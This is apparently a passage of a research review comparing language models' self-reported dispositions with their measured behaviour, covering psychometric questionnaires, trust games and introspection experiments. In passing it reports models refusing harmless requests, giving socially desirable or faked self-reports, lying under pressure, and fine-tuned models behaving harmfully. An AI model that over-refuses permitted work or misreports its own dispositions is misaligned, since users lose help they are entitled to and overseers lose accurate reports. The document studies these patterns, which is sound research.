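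Two studies from 2026 each compared 25 models' self-reports with their behaviour. Both measured dispositions other than trust, such as caution and impulsiveness, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human personality questionnaires might fail with language models because their questions cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 new items about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding detail that nobody asked for. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, for example "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

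The models came from 17 developers, and each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new session. Contreras used factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Suppose models that agree with the statement about over-refusing also tend to agree that ambiguous requests are potentially risky. Factor analysis treats both answers as signs of one underlying tendency, or factor, and gives each statement a loading that measures how strongly it is linked to the factor. Contreras kept the 100 statements with a loading of at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on all the others.

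These statements formed five factors, though the number was partly a judgement. A standard statistical rule gave 19, most of them small, and Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors. The same five appeared in both the first 15 runs and the last 15. But all the runs used the same 25 models, so the match is better evidence that these models answer consistently than that other models would produce the same factors.

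To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five responses to each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses. Three language models acted as AI judges and rated the full set, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. People and AI judges used the same five statements, one for each factor. The responsiveness statement was about whether the response addressed the user's particular situation or was generic.

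The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
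| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, so the models must have differed visibly, but their self-reports did not reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report scored it as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even this result is not conclusive, because the correlation was .35 on the four requests designed to bring out guardedness, with a confidence interval from −.05 to .62.

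Verbosity did best, although models that described themselves as more verbose had only a slight tendency to write more words (a correlation of .12). The verbosity statements are mostly about disclaimers and unrequested extras, which a model can add to a short response.

The average correlation is .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. This interval overlaps the human benchmark of .10 to .20 for general trust measures, so the result doesn't show that models' self-reports are worse predictors than people's answers about trust. Correcting for noise raises the average to about .15, still below the noise-corrected human figure of about .25. Nearly all of the .15 comes from verbosity, and the other four factors average about .01. The comparison is loose because the human figures concern money passed in a game, while the models' figures concern ratings of written responses.

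### Why AI judges might agree with self-reports

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings, although the two sets of ratings correlated at .59 with each other. Someone who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would conclude that it worked fairly well.

Part of the gap comes from noise in the human ratings. People rated far fewer responses than the AI judges did, and the reliability of their ratings of responsiveness was .47. If people and AI judges were measuring the same thing and the AI judges made no errors, this noise would reduce the correlation of .53 to .53 × √.47, or about .36, which would account for about half the gap.

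The rest could be chance. The difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (p = .042), and would not be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. Contreras also tried a test that allows for noise. If the self-reports and the two sets of ratings had only responsiveness in common, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The actual correlation was lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

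Another possibility is that language models share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model could use this idea to describe itself, and an AI judge could use it to rate responses, while people may look for something slightly different. Contreras found that length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement, so any shared standard must be subtler.

The scoring could also explain the correlation of .53. Disagreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness statements raises a model's score, even though some of the statements are close to opposites. One is about treating instructions as a starting point, and another is about following them exactly as stated. All 26 deference statements are scored the same way, so a model that rejected every statement would get the highest possible score for both responsiveness and deference. Both scores may therefore partly measure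 how reluctant a model is to agree with statements. If more capable models are more reluctant, and AI judges prefer those models' responses, the correlation could arise without any self-knowledge. The study did not test this.

The finding is sensitive to scoring. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly combined statements that pointed in opposite directions. Correcting this weakened the evidence for a shared standard and removed a positive correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness.

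Self-reports also depended on the format of the questions. The 60 situations covered the same habits as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. At least one of the two questionnaires must therefore be a poor guide to behaviour.

### Turning statements into situations

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour much more closely. They took statements from established questionnaires on four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They then built a test around each statement:

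1. They reworded the statement as a recommendation. "I am quick to express an opinion", for example, would become advice that people should be quick to express theirs. Of 260 statements, 155 could be reworded in this way.
2. A language model wrote 16 situations for each recommendation, in which a user asks for advice on a choice between two actions. One action fits the recommendation and the other goes against it.
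3. Three people checked each situation, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved.
4. Ten other people said which action they thought was better.
5. Each of the 25 models advised the user 20 times, in its own words, and another language model recorded which action it had recommended.

In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

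The rewording matters because a model's behaviour in these situations is the advice it gives. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that says it puts itself in other people's shoes could mean the user's or the friend's. A statement about what the model recommends is easier to compare with its advice. The reworded items also describe the measured behaviour more closely than in most trust research, which uses general opinions about people to predict a payment. However, advising someone else to take a risk is different from taking it oneself, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would play a trust game.

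### When a mismatch is informative

A mismatch between a model's statement and its advice is hardest to interpret when people agree on the right choice. A model may generally recommend considering other people's views and still advise against it when the other person's view is plainly harmful. Most people would do the same, and the advice doesn't make the general statement false. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on situations where less than 70 per cent of people agreed. A model's own leaning should have more influence on its advice when there is no obvious answer.

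Even in these situations, self-reports predicted advice poorly. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Within each trait, the models' self-report scores often failed to predict how they ranked on behaviour. A model that agreed more with one statement than another did not consistently give more advice in line with the first, and for several traits it tended to give less.

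The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence against the questionnaires than it seems, because the midpoint of a questionnaire doesn't correspond to choosing an action half the time. Two models might rate their impulsiveness at 2 and 3 out of 7, but recommend the impulsive action in 55 and 70 per cent of situations. Both ratings would appear to contradict the models' behaviour, but they would still rank the models correctly. The questionnaires' failure to rank the tested models correctly is stronger evidence against them.

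The models also gave very similar advice, which left fewer differences to predict. Where people were evenly divided, each model recommended the same action in more than 91 per cent of its repeated responses, on average. Agreement was above 80 per cent even among ten models from different series. The prompt required exactly one recommended action in no more than two sentences, because the models otherwise tended to hedge. This may have exaggerated how firmly each model favoured one action, but it doesn't explain why different models favoured the same one.

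### Twenty-five models are too few

A study of 25 independent models can detect only a strong link. A correlation must reach about .40 to be significant, which is twice the upper end of the human benchmark. The number of respondents needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation r is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. For a correlation of .20, z is .2027 and n is about 194. With only 25 models, the chance of detecting that correlation is about 16 per cent, and any significant estimate would be at least double the true value. The study would need a true correlation of about .53 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

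Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. Contreras's 30 repetitions made each model's score more precise, but the correlations still rested on 25 models.

The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful for models from the same developer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested another set of 25 models on 38 games, including the trust game. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four most capable models each cooperated in 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, so on this measure the four together provide little more information than one of them would.

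An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 25 models come from five families of five, and that models in the same family have a correlation of .6 with each other on both the questionnaire and the behaviour. The number of independent models that would provide the same information is roughly

25 ÷ (1 + 4 × .6 × .6) = 10.

With ten independent models, a correlation must reach about .63 to be significant. Contreras's sample was better, because 13 of the 17 developers contributed only one model. But the similar advice in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study suggests that models from different developers aren't necessarily independent.

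Affonso's results do concern trust itself, and the models differ enough to make a test worthwhile. On an index of trust from 0 to 1, based on three trust games, scores ranged from .03 for GPT-5 Nano to .66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The study included no questionnaire, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would also report more trust. The most capable models played each game only once against each programmed opponent, which makes their individual scores less certain.

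### Forecasting from past choices

Researchers can forecast a model's choices by watching it make a few, instead of asking it how it behaves. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in games of strategy in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. Their method learned how a model played from only five to ten scenarios, then accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in its behaviour in new scenarios on average, and up to 70 per cent. In humans, general trust measures account for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

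The contrast suggests that past choices predict behaviour better than questionnaires do, as the index of past trusting behaviour did at Harvard, but the two figures measure different things. Some scenarios probably encourage cooperation in almost any model, so a method could forecast choices in those scenarios with little information about the particular model. A direct comparison would involve giving the same models a trust questionnaire and a few trust games, then testing which better forecast their transfers in new games. It should also include a forecast based on the average model, to show how much either method adds.

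Past choices help predict later ones only while conditions stay similar. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational changed the behaviour of different model families in opposite ways, so a forecast made under one system prompt may fail under another. The size of the payoffs also affects choices, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment with scaled penalties.

A new version of a model can also behave differently from the previous one. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. Behaviour can also change within a single game, in ways that earlier rounds give little reason to expect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

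## How well models can describe their own dispositions

When people say that most people can be trusted, they presumably draw on an impression of their own attitudes and experience. A language model can write the same sentence because those words are likely in that context, regardless of how it would act in a trust game. Whether its stated trust predicts how much it transfers in the game therefore depends partly on how it produced the answer.

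### Where an answer could come from

When asked whether people are honest, a model may repeat a typical opinion from its training data. Models trained on similar text would then give similar answers, so the answers wouldn't show which model sends more money in a trust game. They would predict transfers only if the same text also shaped how the models play.

Developers also train chatbots to present themselves in certain ways, for example as friendly and helpful. A model could learn from this training to sound trusting without learning to send more money in a trust game, in which case its stated trust would not track its transfers.

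A model can also base its answers about trust on the current conversation. Its stated trust may then track its transfers within one session but not in the next, as happened with conformity in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues.

Finally, a model may have a self-model, meaning information about its own dispositions that it uses when it describes itself. If self-models were accurate, models that reported more trust would also transfer more in the trust game, even if the questionnaire and the game were run in separate sessions and the models had learned from the same text.

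Researchers can't tell from a single answer what a model's self-description is based on, so they have changed models' dispositions through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, and checked whether the self-descriptions changed too.

### Models trained to take risks

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on economic choices and then asked the models to describe themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as invented scenarios with a risky and a safe option, such as a 50 per cent chance of a reward and a smaller guaranteed one. A model learned to pick the same kind of option every time, but the data never stated which option was risky.

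Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They asked the risk-trained model whether it preferred risk or safety, which way it thought its training had shifted its choices between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. All its answers matched the trained behaviour.

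The original experiment included models trained towards risk and models trained towards caution, and both kinds could report their tendency. Human text and general training in self-presentation don't explain why their self-descriptions differed. The models also couldn't have inferred their tendency from the conversation, because it contained none of their earlier choices. Training them to make risky or cautious choices must also have changed their self-descriptions, so they had at least some access to a trained disposition.

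A model's access to its own dispositions may be quite simple. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect in Gemma 3 12B with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity. When they translated the vector from safety training into words, the closest matches included "cautious" and "lowering". Fine-tuning seems to have pushed the model towards a general idea of caution, which then influenced both its choices and its self-description. The model could describe itself this way without having observed its own choices. This hardly matters for predicting behaviour, since the self-description and the choices still change together.

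In a harder test, reported in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by 100 fictional decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per decision-maker but not the weights. The models then made new choices and, in separate sessions, reported how heavily they weighed each attribute.

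The weights the models reported correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. When the models answered the same questions before fine-tuning, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After the models were trained to report some decision-makers' weights accurately, the correlations for the others reached about .75. These figures compare attributes within one model, so the human benchmark doesn't apply to them.

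Self-descriptions can also follow broader changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on data that made them behave harmfully, then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.

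### Why this need not extend to trust

None of these experiments measured trust, and all of them used dispositions that researchers had deliberately trained. A chatbot's willingness to pass money to a stranger, by contrast, is usually a by-product of training for other purposes. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a paper on teaching models to report what they have learned, describes models' self-awareness as unreliable without such teaching.

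Even deliberate training can change a model's behaviour long before it changes the model's self-description. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B using the same kind of fictional decision-makers and tested it at several points. By step 1,000, its choices correlated .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only .25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations were .92 and .83. If training for larger transfers stopped at a similarly early point, a model could become much more trusting in the game but hardly report the change.

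How well a model can report a preference seems to depend on where in the model the preference appears. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the later version of Qwen relied on somewhat earlier layers for its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms for putting a preference into words can use it only if it appears early enough. In support of this, a smaller Qwen model that couldn't report its preferences accurately became much better at it when the researchers trained only roughly the first quarter to half of its layers.

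Models' self-reports don't always reflect their risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added steering vectors to four open models while the models played risk games or answered questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the answers in 31 of 40 tests but the choices in none. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed the choices in all 16 tests but the answers only weakly.

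This seems inconsistent with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose vectors changed both. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. A vector built from choices in one of the risk games kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other, so it had probably captured how to play that game rather than a general taste for risk. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning data covered many scenarios, and a general idea of risk may have been the easiest thing for a model to learn from them.

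Trust games are a difficult case on this account, because transfers depend on more than beliefs about people. A model trained to notice that tripling the money leaves the pair with more in total could transfer more without being pushed towards the idea of trust. When Kumar and colleagues retrained Qwen on accounts of exploitation, for example, its stated trust fell but its transfers rose above those of the original model.

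A model that describes one of its dispositions accurately does not necessarily have a general ability to observe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues took vectors that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking and applied them while it answered questions about computer code. Only 18 to 22 per cent of the answers described the code as insecure. This suggests that each kind of training produces its own self-description. It isn't a failure of self-knowledge, because a risk-seeking model need not write insecure code.

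In a direct test, researchers would fine-tune some copies of a model to pass large amounts and others to pass small amounts in many different stories about lending and sharing, none of which mentioned trust. They would then give each copy a trust scale in a new session. If the generous copies scored higher, this would show that models' ability to describe their trained dispositions extends to trust.

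### Predicting oneself better than another model can

A model may not need self-knowledge to predict its own behaviour correctly if anyone could have made the same prediction. In an early test of this, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared how well two models predicted the behaviour of the first. The models had to predict, for example, the second character of the first model's response to a given prompt, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. The researchers fine-tuned the first model on correct answers about itself and the second on the same information about the first, then tested both on new tasks.

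Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. When the researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour through more training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old.

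The advantage in self-prediction disappeared for the disposition closest to trust, which was whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. Models also failed to predict features of their own long responses, such as the name of a story's main character.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its response internally and then extracting the feature it was asked about. If they are right, a model might accurately answer "How much would you pass in this game?" because the response is a single number. The general trust question describes no game, so the model has no specific response to work out. People's hypothetical transfers also predict their real ones much better than general trust does, though perhaps for other reasons.

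Critics attribute a model's advantage in predicting itself to similarity, since models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones and a model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), work on this objection found no extra advantage for the same model once similarity was taken into account. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure reported in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), in which a model's judgements about sentences matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

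More recent results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that models, without fine-tuning, estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models estimated them (p = .021). But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that a test can easily give a false impression of self-knowledge. In one earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

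They also re-examined a finding that Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept to their internal activity. Four open models often gave the same report when an unusual prompt had pushed them towards the concept and nothing had been added to their internal activity. The models may have detected that something was odd without identifying the cause. Detecting a momentary state is also different from accurately describing how one generally behaves.

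Blandfort and Pawar tested general behaviour most directly, with 12 models and nine evaluations of conduct such as lying under pressure. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations. When the models saw only a description of the situations, their predictions had an average correlation of .04 with their actual behaviour. This rose to .24 when they saw the exact test questions. However, their predictions of how "capable AI agents in general" would respond to those questions matched their own behaviour about as well, at .28. The models apparently knew little about themselves beyond what they knew about AI agents in general.

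Similarity between AI assistants doesn't fully explain why they predict their own behaviour poorly. On some evaluations they did behave nearly alike, which left each model little to know about itself in particular. But on evaluations of whether an agent followed a company's policies, almost all the reliably measured variation was specific to the model, and self-predictions were still poor. This evidence doesn't concern trust, but it gives little reason to expect a model without special training to know whether it passes more money than other models do.

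### Answers that make a good impression

Models' answers may also be biased toward what is socially desirable. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores moved in the socially approved direction on all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Agreeableness, the trait closest to trust, rose by the same amount.

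The researchers attributed the change to models recognising a personality test. GPT-4 could identify the source from five items more than 90 per cent of the time, and its answers shifted when the researchers told it what the test was, even if it saw only one item. Negatively worded items roughly halved the effect, so a tendency to agree with statements may explain part of it.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four models answering as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models reported better health or habits when they saw a whole questionnaire at once. O'Malley cautions that a longer prompt can change answers for other reasons, such as a more clinical tone. GPT-4o mini also reported more drinking when it saw the full alcohol questionnaire, the opposite of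 social desirability bias.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 personas, first with instructions to answer honestly and then with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 comparisons (nine models and five traits) shifted significantly in the socially desirable direction. When the models had to compare two equally desirable statements, only four of the 45 did. The experiment shows that models can fake their answers on rating scales, but it did not measure how much they do so without being told to.

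In Salecha and colleagues' study, the size of the shift towards approved answers differed greatly between models. With ten items per batch, it was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.18 for Llama 2. A uniform shift would leave the models' ranking unchanged, but with shifts this different, comparing the two models' scores would partly measure how strongly each responded to being tested. It is unknown whether the same happens with trust scales, because neither this study nor the later ones used one.

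### What people can learn from their own past

Human self-knowledge is limited too. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. If people knew exactly how trusting they were, their questionnaire answers might predict transfers better than they do.

A person has a continuing history of acting and seeing the results. Someone who lends a friend money finds out whether the friend repays it, and may remember this when answering a survey about trust. This may partly explain why past behaviour predicted transfers better than general attitudes did at Harvard and in Germany. A chatbot in a new session normally has no record of earlier transfers, and in many experiments it is never told what the recipient did. Training may have changed it in response to its past outputs, but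 without leaving a record it can consult.

When Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of how they had behaved in other situations, the correlation between the models' predicted and actual behaviour rose from .04 to .19. A separate model reading the same records predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of .28. An AI agent that keeps logs of its payments could therefore describe its habits more accurately, but someone else could read the logs and do the same.

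A further problem is that fine-tuning a model on its own record changes its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that the model could end up partly describing what it used to do. People also change over time, but answering a survey about their past probably changes them much less.

### Noisy, biased and absent self-models

A poor self-model can affect the link between stated trust and transfers in different ways. In this invented example, four models transfer different average amounts out of $10, and each column shows the trust scores they might report on a scale from 0 to 10.

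| Model | Average transfer | Noisy self-model | Same bias in every model | Different bias in each model | No self-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| B | $4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| C | $6 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| D | $8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Correlation with transfer | | .75 | 1 | −.89 | 0 |

A noisy self-model makes each score two points too high or too low. The errors are unrelated to the transfers, so they weaken the correlation without changing its sign. Real differences make up 56 per cent of the variation in the scores, so the correlation is .75, the square root of .56, as Spearman's formula predicts. If the errors change from session to session, averaging many answers would bring the correlation back towards 1.

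Adding two points to every score doesn't change the correlation between scores and behaviour, though it would mislead anyone who took the scores literally. But the correlation becomes strongly negative if the least trusting model's score is inflated the most, by seven points, and the most trusting model's score isn't inflated at all. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove this bias, because it is the same each time.

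Bias can also remove the correlation by making every self-report the same. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. It abandoned correct answers more often in some subjects than in others, but a constant prediction can't track those differences.

Without a self-model, the four models in the table answer from a general picture of AI assistants, and small differences in their scores don't reflect differences in their dispositions. The correlation between trust scores and transfers is zero in this case, but it could be positive or negative if something else affected both. For example, a developer might train its models both to speak warmly of people and to guard users' money, so they would score high on trust but transfer little.

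Real models' self-reports sometimes run opposite to their behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues found that two smaller versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the trained preferences, but their self-reports correlated negatively with their choices. In their steering experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues used suitable pairs of vectors to move reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions. This worked in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

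Repeating the questions in new sessions helps to distinguish noise from the other problems. Blandfort and Pawar's models gave consistent predictions about themselves, so noise in those predictions can't explain why their correlation with the models' behaviour was only .04. A longer trust scale or more repetitions would therefore probably not have raised the correlation much.
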